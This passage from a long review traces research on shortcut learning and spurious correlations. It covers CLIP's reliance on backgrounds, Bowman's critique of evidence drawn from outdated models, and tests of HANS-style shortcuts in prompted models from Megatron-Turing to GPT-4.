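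Neither few-shot prompting nor scale removed the problem. With 128 examples in the prompt, average accuracy on the two text datasets rose, but worst-group accuracy barely changed on CivilComments and fell on MultiNLI. As models grew, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or widened, both across three sizes of CLIP and across language models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

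Larger models did have better features. When the researchers trained a classifier on CLIP's features to do as well as possible on its worst group, larger models did better, and the method reached 93.2% on that group in Waterbirds. CLIP can therefore tell the birds apart on any background, but its zero-shot answers still depend on the background.

A simplified model shows why more data of the same kind would not help. Suppose each picture has a label, such as the kind of bird, and a background that matches the label with probability p. Some captions describe the bird and others describe the background. When p is close to 1, both kinds of caption accompany nearly the same pictures, so training gives them nearly the same numerical representations. If the bird is also harder to make out than the background, the image network gives the background more weight. Setlur and colleagues prove that,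 under these conditions, a zero-shot classifier does worse than random guessing on pictures where bird and background disagree, even after unlimited pretraining. The proof assumes very simple networks and only four captions, so it shows how the failure can arise but not how often it does.

Pretraining on the web can also create shortcuts that ImageNet models lack. Text within a picture often matches its caption, so CLIP learned to read. Wang and colleagues printed the names of wrong categories on ImageNet pictures, such as "boathouse" on a bald eagle. They report an average drop of 34.7% and found CLIP far more vulnerable than ordinary classifiers. *From What to How* (2025) also reports that CLIP did significantly worse than simple classifiers on pictures containing text and on ambiguous names like "crane". But CLIP was more robust than those classifiers to spurious visual cues, and larger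 versions of CLIP did better.

### Polar bears on grass

Tests like ImageNet-A used pictures chosen to defeat ImageNet models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built one to defeat CLIP. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and kept for each animal the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best and worst. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. Results for some other models on this set, called CounterAnimal, were:

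| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | 400 million web pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP, base size | 2 billion web pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, large | 2 billion web pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP, largest | 2 billion web pairs | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP, large | 1 billion carefully filtered pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
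| Ordinary classifier, base size | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

The ImageNet classifier lost half as much accuracy as a CLIP model of the same size, the reverse of OpenAI's result. This does not show that ImageNet training is more robust in general, because the test is biased against CLIP just as ImageNet-A is biased against ResNets. Each kind of model does badly on pictures chosen for the weaknesses of its own training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* has a similar bias. The best of the 15 models it tested scored only 37.1%, but its benchmark started from questions that GPT-4o got wrong.

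Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal, which conflicts with the finding that scale does not help. One reason may be that CounterAnimal measures more than the effect of backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, identified which parts of a picture determined CLIP's answer and traced only about 7% of its errors on CounterAnimal to the background. The rates were similar for the easy and hard pictures. When it made errors, CLIP mostly confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

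For a more controlled test, they then used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories on 20 backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, though it barely fell in some categories and fell by more than 50 points in others. The editing probably did little damage to the objects, since human raters scored the pictures 4.86 out of 5 for preserving them, according to the supplement to the published version, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026). Of 18 models, the larger ones were generally more accurate on the new backgrounds, but the share of their errors that came from the background did not fall consistently with size. Among OpenAI's models, that share was 14.0% for the smallest and 15.3% for the most accurate.

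Scale may therefore reduce the number of mistakes without changing how much a model relies on backgrounds. The choice of data had a clearer effect on CounterAnimal. Training on five times as many web pairs cut the base model's drop by about one point, while training on filtered data cut the large model's drop from 16.0 to 9.4 points. OpenAI was right that a model cannot learn the quirks of a benchmark it never trains on, but it can learn the quirks of its pretraining data. A zero-shot test will not detect those quirks if the benchmark shares them.

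## Samuel Bowman objects to evidence from old, weak models

The tests of CLIP and ImageNet classifiers showed that a shortcut found in one kind of model need not appear in another. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, a language-processing researcher at New York University, argued that papers in his field often cited the failures of outdated models as though current models shared them. He called this "underclaiming", his term for any claim that makes the best systems look less capable than they are.

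Bowman posted the first version of his paper in October 2021 under the title *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*, and ACL, a leading natural language processing conference, published the paper in 2022. It is the best-documented statement of the reply that shortcuts reflect weak models, because Bowman names and quotes the papers he criticises.

### Bowman's own datasets

Bowman accepted the findings about artifacts. He began by crediting several studies, including those by Niven and Kao and by McCoy and colleagues, with showing that standard tests had led to unrealistically positive claims. He had also helped build SNLI and MultiNLI, and he was a coauthor of the paper by Gururangan and colleagues that found crowd workers' writing habits in those datasets hinted at the correct labels.

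Bowman told his former doctoral adviser, Chris Potts, in *Podcast episode* (2023), that models had scored very well on SNLI without seeming impressive in general. He suspected that they had memorised a huge number of small facts, such as which label usually goes with a Frisbee, a dog and the outdoors. For MultiNLI, he and his colleagues therefore collected ten kinds of text and kept five out of the training data. To his surprise, models did about as well on the unfamiliar kinds as on the familiar ones. He guesses that the dataset's shortcuts worked on all ten.

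Bowman also criticized benchmarks. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) called evaluation in the field broken because unreliable and biased systems scored so highly that better ones had little room to show improvement.

### A quarterback named Jeff Dean

Bowman's main example of a misused result was *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* by Jia and Liang (2017). They worked with SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. A system can often find the answer by looking for a sentence that shares words with the question. To test for this shortcut, Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. They made these distractors in four steps:

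1. A program changes key words in the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" asks about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers separately correct the grammar, and three others discard any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

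A question can therefore have up to five distractors. In the main test, AddSent, the system faces each of them and only its worst answer counts. If S is the set of distractors for question q about paragraph p, system f's score is

AddSent(f) = average over all questions of min F1(f(p + s, q)), with s ranging over S.

F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100. A second test, AddOneSent, uses one distractor chosen at random.

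One system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. When the paragraph also contained the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean. On AddSent, a test that adds sentences like this, the average score of 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from AddSent counting the worst of five answers. Someone who gets 5% of questions wrong will make at least one mistake in five tries 23% of the time. On AddOneSent, which doesn't count the worst answer, people scored 89.2.

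### Two years of progress

Bowman compared the 2017 system with the best score on ordinary SQuAD with two newer models, using results from *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020). The last column gives the difference between the SQuAD and AddSent scores.

| Model | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent | Loss on AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
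| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 | 42 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 | 20 |

The error on AddSent (100 minus the score) fell by half in two years, from 61 to 31. Bowman concluded that there was no reason to expect current models to fail as often as the 2017 systems, or in the same way. Yet Linzen had cited the 2017 result to support a statement about "current deep learning systems" in general. Bowman was right about the citation, but Linzen's conclusion did not depend on it, because the HANS study, which Linzen co-wrote, had found a severe failure of the same general kind in BERT.

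The improvement is probably smaller than it looks in the table. ReasoNet had the best ordinary score in 2017, but Mnemonic Reader was more robust, scoring 46.6 on AddSent. The scoring may also differ. Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions and gave each at most one distractor in AddOneSent, whereas Zhou and colleagues list 1,787 AddOneSent questions. The extra questions may be originals without a distractor, and if Zhou and colleagues included them in their averages, their figures are too high to compare directly with those from 2017. A loss of 20 points is also still larger than the 13 points people lost.

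The table is also poor evidence that size caused the improvement. XLNet-Base is about as large as BERT-Base and differs from it mainly in its pretraining, while the 2017 systems predate this kind of pretraining. Zhou and colleagues' results on natural language inference separate the effect of size from that of data more clearly. Zhou and colleagues trained each model ten times on SNLI and MultiNLI together and averaged the results. The last three columns of their results come from a set of "stress tests", each aimed at one known weakness.

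| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Word overlap | Negation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (before BERT) | 77.4% | 49.9% | 58.0% | 51.6% | 21.0% |
| BERT-base | 84.7% | 62.3% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 39.0% |
| BERT-large | 86.6% | 72.4% | 64.5% | 62.3% | 49.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.6% | 72.5% | 63.4% | 57.4% | 52.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0% | 75.9% | 63.1% | 60.0% | 61.3% |

Making BERT larger raised its score on HANS by ten points, and so did pretraining the smaller model on RoBERTa's larger body of text. Size and data therefore helped about equally on HANS, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had found that only pretraining helped when the topic or style of the text changed. On word overlap, the largest RoBERTa scored only five points higher than a pre-BERT model, though it led by almost 13 points on MultiNLI. An old result may therefore be badly out of date for one shortcut and still nearly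 right for another, and researchers can only find out which by rerunning the test.

A single rerun may not be enough. The same model, trained from a different random start, could score ten points higher or lower on the numbers test, although its MultiNLI score hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues traced this mainly to the items in such tests, which are so similar that a model tends to get many of them right or wrong together.

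### Three years behind

To see how common outdated evidence was, Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, another major conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, which is striking even for a small sample, and five examined only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. In a similar check of a late-2021 conference, the gap was two years.

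Bowman acknowledged that good analysis takes time and that researchers often keep an old model to reproduce an earlier effect. He was more critical of papers that tested only BERT. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a Microsoft model from 2020, work with nearly the same software, so repeating the analysis on them would usually have taken little extra effort.

His example of what such papers could miss is the Winograd schema, a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader must work out that "it" means the trophy. On the SuperGLUE version of this task, BERT did slightly worse than chance and DeBERTa scored 96%. Bowman recalled in the interview with Potts that the first papers to use an earlier benchmark, including the BERT paper, had left out its Winograd task as impossible.

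This contrast shows that BERT's failure did not predict what later models could do. To show that DeBERTa used common sense, researchers would also need a version of the task designed, like HANS, so that likely shortcuts fail.

Some papers went further and treated an argument about definitions as an experimental finding. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman found this convincing under that definition, but it implies nothing about how well a model will do on text-only tasks. Prasetya Utama and others nevertheless cited it that year as showing that large models are "simply better in leveraging biased patterns", a claim about behaviour. Citations like this one could turn a modest finding about particular models into the strong claim that no language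 model will ever do more than exploit shortcuts.

### Tests made from a model's mistakes

Bowman also objected to adversarially collected tests, for which people write questions while interacting with a model and keep those it gets wrong. A model that errs on 40% of all possible questions and one that errs on 0.1% would each score zero on a test made only from its own errors. A similar model would also do badly, whatever its ability. Even a person could score zero, because careful readers disagree about many inference questions, and a test could consist entirely of questions on which that person disagrees with the majority. Bowman concluded that an absolute score on such a test is meaningless as a measure of ability.

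In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, he added that such tests can distort the ranking of models, because they penalise the models most similar to the one the question writers were trying to fool. He still considered the method useful for producing training data and studying how a model fails. For benchmarks, he recommended paying careful workers to write a representative set of questions and checking each one thoroughly. This had become more practical because, with pretrained models, a benchmark no longer needed its own huge training set.

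The argument applies to ANLI, the inference test on which GPT-3 did poorly, because its writers wrote items to fool particular models. It is much weaker against the studies behind the shortcut objection. McCoy and colleagues guessed their shortcuts in advance, and Niven and Kao added a reversed copy of every test item, so neither test was made up of items chosen because a model got them wrong. Gururangan and colleagues' "hard" items come closer, since they are the ones a simple classifier got wrong, but the models tested on them were of a different kind. AddSent counts each system's worst answer, but the 2017 systems also did badly on AddOneSent, which does not.

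### Whether fighting hype was the cause

Bowman thought researchers were underclaiming in reaction to hype. He told Potts that he had heard colleagues treat exaggerating a system's abilities as a serious offence and understating them as excusable or even desirable. He argued that understatement could backfire, because a company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who call it useless, even when they are right that it is biased. Understating progress would also leave people unprepared for much more capable systems, which he thought could be catastrophic. He expected larger-scale training to keep improving language models, but saw no reason to believe it would satisfactorily fix their social biases.

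When Bowman posted a draft online for comments, one reader agreed with his criticism of particular papers but not with his explanation. The reader wrote that researchers in many fields, including fields with no hype to counter, understate how well existing methods work because they want their own method to look better, need an unsolved problem to justify their work, and copy citations carelessly. One of the papers Bowman criticised had cited Jia and Liang to describe a problem that its own new system was meant to solve, so its authors were unlikely to have been trying to lower expectations of language technology.

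Another reader gave the example of a new paper on moral judgement, which compared its model's score of 91% with 52% for GPT-3, about the level of chance. According to this reader, GPT-3 reached 84% in the same paper with a better prompt and some solved examples, but the abstract left that out.

Bowman largely agreed. He had discussed these motives in an earlier draft, but cut the discussion partly to save space and partly to keep the trust of the people he was criticising. He conceded that the result was a little too charitable. He also pointed out that a growing share of researchers analyse models instead of building them, and so have no rival method to promote. His main complaint, about misleading citations, does not depend on the motives behind them.

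Potts also worried about people who wrote to him with plans such as screening job applicants with a model trained on film reviews. He was tempted to tell them flatly that it could not work. Bowman replied that hype was real, that he had written his paper for other researchers, and that rigorous evidence would be enough to stop such a plan.

Bowman proposed that researchers who report a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The HANS paper meets this standard because it tested BERT, which was still close to the best available in early 2019. The fault lay with those who kept citing such results for years without naming the model.

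### Shortcut tests on later models

The review by Du and colleagues shows how long older models remained central to the subject. Although its title refers to large language models and it appeared two years after the far larger GPT-3, it concentrates on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Du and colleagues state this limit openly, as Bowman's rule would require. They report that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa generalised consistently better than smaller ones, and they cite evidence that an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa-base did better on HANS than a BERT-base trained with methods designed to resist shortcuts. Anyone who worked only on repairing BERT could therefore have spent years on a problem that better pretraining would have reduced more.

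Gupta and colleagues addressed Bowman's complaint directly in 2023. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and ran them on tests that researchers commonly used between 2020 and 2022. For each test, the table gives the best score by any model that scored at least 85 on the ordinary test, and how far that model fell below its ordinary score.

| Test | Best score | Shortfall (points) |
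|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, hard items | 88.4 | 3.0 |
| SNLI, hard items | 85.5 | 6.6 |
| AddOneSent | 85.0 | 8.8 |
| AddSent | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| HANS, constituent rule | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence rule | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| Paraphrase pairs with swapped words | 50.9 | 42.2 |

Bowman's expectation held up well on the tests he discussed. The loss on AddSent had shrunk from 42 points in 2017 to about 10, which was less than people had lost. Models had also become much better at the hard SNLI items, on which the best model of 2018 scored 72.7%. But the best models still did badly on two of the three HANS shortcuts and scored near chance on the swapped-word pairs.

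Gupta and colleagues took models trained to spot duplicate questions and ran them on 53 small tests of basic skills, such as handling negation and synonyms. Every model scored above 89% on the ordinary test, but none exceeded 95% on even half of the small ones. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests a larger version of a model scored 10 points lower than a smaller one. Llama-2, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, did no better than an older model with 11 billion.

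Better training data helped more with the worst failures. When the researchers fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter model on WANLI, a more carefully made inference dataset, it no longer failed badly on any part of HANS or on the hard SNLI items. However, its accuracy on WANLI's own test was only 78.3%, which left less room for a drop on the other tests. The result suggests that much of the remaining weakness came from the older datasets, as one would expect from the GPT-3 paper's criticism of narrow fine-tuning.

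Gupta and colleagues also found that some reported failures were exaggerated. One popular program replaces words with near-synonyms until a model changes its answer. By the usual measure, it succeeded against a version of GPT-2 on 94.9% of inference questions. When they counted only cases where the correct answer had stayed the same and a simple detector had not flagged the tampering, the rate fell to 6%. This was an extreme case because they had trained the detector on that program's own output, but success rates also dropped substantially for the other programs. Often the new words had changed the meaning, so the model had been right to change its answer.

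By Bowman's standard, this study is also evidence from weaker models. The researchers used GPT-4 to check labels but did not test its robustness, and they left out the largest models because of the cost. Stronger models also had this problem, though. In late 2022, Bowman and Potts disagreed about whether the best language models could handle negation, then decided they were both right. The models reasoned well when the problem was presented as a natural story but badly when it was a formal exercise. Bowman said that they "fall apart" on an exam designed to stress these abilities.

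Work from 2024 supports the same conclusion. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested large language models on a suite of shortcuts, mainly in natural language inference, and concluded that few-shot prompting was not enough to prevent models from using them. It suggests that asking models to reason in steps may help, although Gupta and colleagues had found no such benefit when they tried step-by-step prompts on an 11-billion-parameter model with sets of nearly identical questions. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, describe a growing number of studies that find shortcuts in large models. That number rules out the simplest version of the reply, that shortcuts were a defect of BERT and its contemporaries, though it does not measure how often large models fail.

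## Microsoft and Nvidia test prompting on a shortcut benchmark

Bowman wanted researchers to run shortcut tests on current models. In January 2022, three months after his first draft, a team from Microsoft and Nvidia did this with a model it had just built. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Most of the paper is about engineering, but one section examines the suggestion by Brown and colleagues, in the GPT-3 paper, that learning from a prompt avoids overfitting to narrow data. Smith and colleagues agreed with them about why fine-tuned models pick up shortcuts, and wanted to know how far prompting solved the problem.

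### Prompting with HANS examples

Microsoft and Nvidia used HANS, which labels every item with one of 30 grammatical constructions. They turned each sentence pair into a true-or-false question, on which guessing scores 50%, and took whichever answer the model gave the higher probability as its response. The solved examples in the prompts came from HANS's training set. Nobody had published HANS results for a prompted model, so they also ran GPT-2 for comparison.

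| Model | Parameters | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 54.8% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
| Megatron-Turing | 530 billion | 51.6% | 60.0% | 73.2% |

With no examples, the larger model did no better than GPT-2. This was partly due to the format, since the model assigned an average of only 70% of its probability to "True" and "False" combined. Adding two examples raised this to 100% and reduced a strong bias towards one of the answers. As Branwen would have expected, the zero-shot score was a poor measure of what the model could do.

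Smith and colleagues also tested copies of the large model saved at different points in pretraining, the last after 270 billion tokens. Longer pretraining improved accuracy. Most copies did best with two examples, and only the last kept improving with more examples. This is good evidence that the amount of training matters, because the copies were all the same size. The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker evidence that size matters, because the two models also had different training data.

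The choice of examples mattered too. The model answered "does not follow" more often when more of the examples had that label. When both examples in a two-example prompt had the label "follows", accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73%, which may be where the 73.2% in the table comes from. The order of the examples also had an effect, and mixing the labels worked better than grouping them.

The highest score came from changing how the researchers read the model's answers. Normally the answer is "True" if

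s = log P(True) − log P(False)

is above zero. A model biased towards "False" has too low an s on every item, so zero is the wrong cut-off even if s is reliably higher for true items. By adding examples and moving the cut-off, Smith and colleagues reached 78.6%, slightly above the 76% that crowd workers had averaged. That figure shows how well the model's probabilities separate the two kinds of item. Someone who simply asked the model a question would get a right answer less often.

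These scores are also no better than earlier scores from fine-tuning. In Tu and colleagues' tests, the largest RoBERTa, with about 1/1,500 as many parameters, had scored 77.1% after fine-tuning on MultiNLI without any HANS examples.

### Matched and mismatched examples

To find out what the model was learning from its prompt, Smith and colleagues varied where the examples came from:

1. Take a test item, such as the reversed passive "The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers."
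2. In the mismatched condition, draw the solved examples only from the other 29 constructions. This was their standard setting.
3. In the unrestricted condition, draw them from all 30, so that some may be reversed passives too.
4. Add more examples and see whether accuracy rises or falls.

In the unrestricted condition, a prompt with k random examples has a 1 − (29/30)^k chance of including at least one example with the same construction as the test item. That chance is 7% for two examples, 24% for eight and 66% for 32.

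Accuracy rose substantially with more examples in the unrestricted condition and tended to fall in the mismatched one. The constructions in the examples affected accuracy, so the examples did more than explain the format. Smith and colleagues concluded that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning because it works best when the examples match the test. It therefore "cannot be seen as an automatic solution to the problem of overfitting" on narrow data. They also reached a conclusion that favoured scale, because the fully trained large model improved even with mismatched examples.

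A model could produce both results by copying the label of the most similar example in the prompt. Every HANS item of a given construction has the same right answer, so a model could answer a reversed passive correctly by copying the label of another one. With mismatched examples, the most similar sentence might be a passive whose hypothesis does follow, and copying its label would give the wrong answer. If the model was copying labels, prompting would look even more prone to shortcuts than Smith and colleagues supposed.

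### The shortcuts that remained

Smith and colleagues also reported accuracy for each construction with 32 examples and corrected probabilities. The table shows the average of these results for each shortcut, alongside McCoy and colleagues' figures for BERT.

| Rule | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where it is wrong | Megatron-Turing where it is right | Megatron-Turing where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
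| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% | 64% | 98% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% | 84% | 61% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% | 76% | 70% |

The prompted model got 95% of reversed passives right, whereas BERT had got them all wrong. On lexical overlap, it did better on examples where the rule fails than on those where the rule works. Smith and colleagues think the model was still partly judging by resemblance. It tended to answer "True" when the hypothesis appeared word for word in the premise and "False" when the words were rearranged, which is also a shortcut, though a weaker one than BERT's.

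Some of the remaining errors were on sentences that also confuse people. The model scored 26% on items like "The managers heard the secretary resigned", where a reader may at first think that the managers heard the secretary. But it scored only 46% on items like "The secretary and the lawyers called the president", which plainly implies that the secretary called the president.

### Shortcuts planted in the prompt

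HANS tests for shortcuts a model has already learned, while Tang and colleagues tested whether a model would learn a new one from its prompt. They gave the model four solved examples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to those with one of the labels. They then added the same sentence to test examples with the other label. A model that relied on the meaning of the text would give the same answers with or without the added sentence.

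They ran the test on three sets of reviews and one of offensive posts, using either that sentence or a common word as the planted cue. These are the averages over the four datasets for the OPT models:

| Parameters | Accuracy without the cue | Points lost with the word | Points lost with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84% | 9 | 30 |
| 2.7 billion | 83% | 5 | 31 |
| 6.7 billion | 87% | 9 | 30 |
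| 13 billion | 90% | 19 | 33 |

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. The averages support this only weakly, since the performance drop from the sentence hardly changed with model size, and only the largest model dropped noticeably more from the word. On product reviews, the sentence hurt the largest model least. The trend mostly reversed when models had to extract a film director's name from a text, where the drop from one cue shrank from 16 points for the smallest OPT model to 7 for the largest.

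The evidence that models use planted shortcuts at all is much stronger. Adding the cue only to the prompt, or only to the test texts, changed accuracy little, so the larger drop came from the link between cue and label. Adding the cue to one example in eight was enough to cause a drop, and a bigger one than adding it to half of them. Choosing prompts that worked well on ordinary reviews did not prevent the drop, although it shrank as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

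### A bet that paid off by luck

A prompt can contain a shortcut that nobody put there on purpose. The betting task described earlier, which *Inverse Scaling* calls Hindsight Neglect, has ten solved examples, all correctly labeled. The right answer depends on the bet's expected value, the sum of each possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability. For the test item below, this is 0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70.

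| | Bet | Expected value | Outcome | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 91% chance of losing $900, 9% of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No |
| Example | 30% chance of losing $5, 70% of winning $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes |
| Test item | 94% chance of losing $50, 6% of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No |

Expected value and outcome give the same answer in all ten examples but different answers in the test item. People who checked a sample of the answers agreed with every one, so the task is clear to people. Models began to score below chance once their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations.

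In *Inverse Scaling*, models from DeepMind and Anthropic showed this decline strongly. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports tests of Google's PaLM on all eleven prize-winning tasks from the contest behind *Inverse Scaling*. Accuracy on six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, fell as the model grew and then recovered at 540 billion parameters, while accuracy on four others kept falling. The proposed explanation is that a medium-sized model can do only an easier task, such as noticing who won in Hindsight Neglect, while a large enough model can do the intended one. GPT-4 also did well on Hindsight Neglect, though OpenAI may have given it further training that helped. Trends among smaller models therefore did not reliably predict how larger ones would perform, which weakens any general claim that scale makes prompt shortcuts worse.

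The contest's other task with misleading examples gives nine algebra problems whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, then a test problem whose answer is 39. A model can get the test problem right without doing algebra if it copies the most common answer, but it gets it wrong if it copies the latest one. Larger GPT-3 models did worse than smaller ones, larger PaLM models did better, and GPT-4 was almost perfect.

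### HANS shortcuts in prompts for GPT-4

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined the two kinds of test by building HANS shortcuts into prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt contained eight examples that shared one HANS construction and one label, and eight ordinary SNLI pairs with the opposite label. A model could therefore label all 16 correctly just by checking for the construction. The test used 2,000 new items with that construction, and the hypothesis followed from the premise in half of them.

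A model that relied only on the construction would get one half entirely right and the other entirely wrong, a gap of 100 points. The table shows the gap with no examples, with prompts that linked the construction to "follows", and with prompts that linked it to "does not follow".

| Construction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1 → 6 → 8 | 0 → 0 → 0 |
| Relative clause, overlap type | 16 → 7 → 9 | 2 → 1 → 1 |
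| Relative clause, subsequence type | 10 → 23 → 6 | 9 → 1 → 0 |
| Prepositional phrase | 16 → 11 → 22 | 8 → 0 → 0 |
| Verbs such as "knew" and "believed" | 81 → 86 → 30 | 84 → 66 → 98 |
| Adverbs such as "clearly" and "hopefully" | 85 → 92 → 39 | 29 → 39 → 5 |

The shortcut barely affected GPT-4 on four of the six constructions. Examples meant to mislead it even raised its accuracy on prepositional phrases from 96% to 100% when the construction was paired with "does not follow". GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead, the opposite of what one would expect from Tang and colleagues' claim about size, though the two models may differ in more than size.

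GPT-4 did poorly when the answer depended on the verb. "The professors knew that the students ran" implies that the students ran, but the same sentence with "believed" does not. When the examples in the prompt linked this construction to "does not follow", GPT-4 gave nearly the same answer to every question and scored 51%. However, it had scored only 58% without examples, so the prompt mostly strengthened an existing bias.

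A more arbitrary cue reversed the ranking. Wang and colleagues took 16 negative film reviews, inserted the meaningless token "cf" into eight and relabelled those eight as positive. GPT-4 classed 89% of test reviews containing "cf" as positive, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5. This may be less of a failure than it looks, because the reviewers' opinions could not explain those labels. When the researchers started from 16 randomly chosen reviews, the rates were 11% for GPT-4 and 17% for GPT-3.5.

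Examples in the prompt can also stop a model from relying on a shortcut. On four grammar tasks from the dataset that Warstadt and colleagues used, Wang and colleagues added an example that nearly copied the test sentence but had the opposite label. On the hardest task, adding it to 16 random examples raised GPT-4's accuracy from 54% to 87%. A model could also score well by always giving the opposite of the last label, so the gain may overstate GPT-4's grasp of the grammar.

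### Training a model to resist

If models learn how to use a prompt during training, better training might teach them to ignore shortcuts in it. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* by training a small network on two million sequences of labelled pictures from the Waterbirds dataset. At first the network memorised the task, ignored the examples and did worse when the bird and background didn't match.

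They then scrambled the picture data differently in each sequence, which forced the network to use the examples, and had it answer questions in which the background no longer predicted the bird. On Waterbirds, the new network matched or beat standard methods, but its resistance to the misleading background did not carry over to new tasks with other misleading features. Training on many artificial tasks helped, but it remained fragile when an unfamiliar task had a very strong misleading feature.

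### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, ran a newer version of the mismatched test, giving five models eight examples from SNLI and testing them on HANS. They also tested a prompt that argued for every possible label of each example, so that the model would do the same before answering. The last column shows a separate test on paraphrase pairs with swapped words, where the prompt's examples came from ordinary paraphrase data.

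| Model | SNLI | HANS | HANS, arguing for every label | Swapped-word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 88% | 89% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 87% | 88% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 73% | 85% | 58% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 85% | 81% | 84% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8-billion version) | 60% | 75% | 82% | 49% |

The best two models clearly beat Megatron-Turing's 73% without any HANS examples in the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash only matched that score. Considering every label improved accuracy on HANS for all five models but lowered it on SNLI for four. The swapped-word pairs remained hard, as they had been for fine-tuned models. These are overall accuracies, so they may hide a gap between items where a shortcut works and items where it fails.

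Examples can also correct a model's reliance on the wrong features. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress the longer it reasoned. With 16 solved examples, it kept relying mainly on study hours. The examples were drawn at random from the same set of students as the test, so the result fits Smith and colleagues' finding that matched examples help. Longer reasoning did little harm on the older prize tasks.

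In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested a possible remedy on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four training methods made the models follow that hint less. The benefit was smaller, on average, for five other kinds of cue, two of which were wrong or misleading solved examples. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. If the same is true of solved examples, this training would also make models learn less from good ones.

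## Interviews on scale and out-of-distribution generalization, and the causal-confusion rejoinder

Ethan Caballero and Irina Rish had both studied how to stop networks from learning shortcuts, and both became enthusiastic about scaling. They worked at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, where Rish taught and Caballero was a student. The American Physical Society's listing for Rish's March 2022 talk, *Towards General and Robust Deep Learning at Scale*, includes papers they wrote together on each subject.

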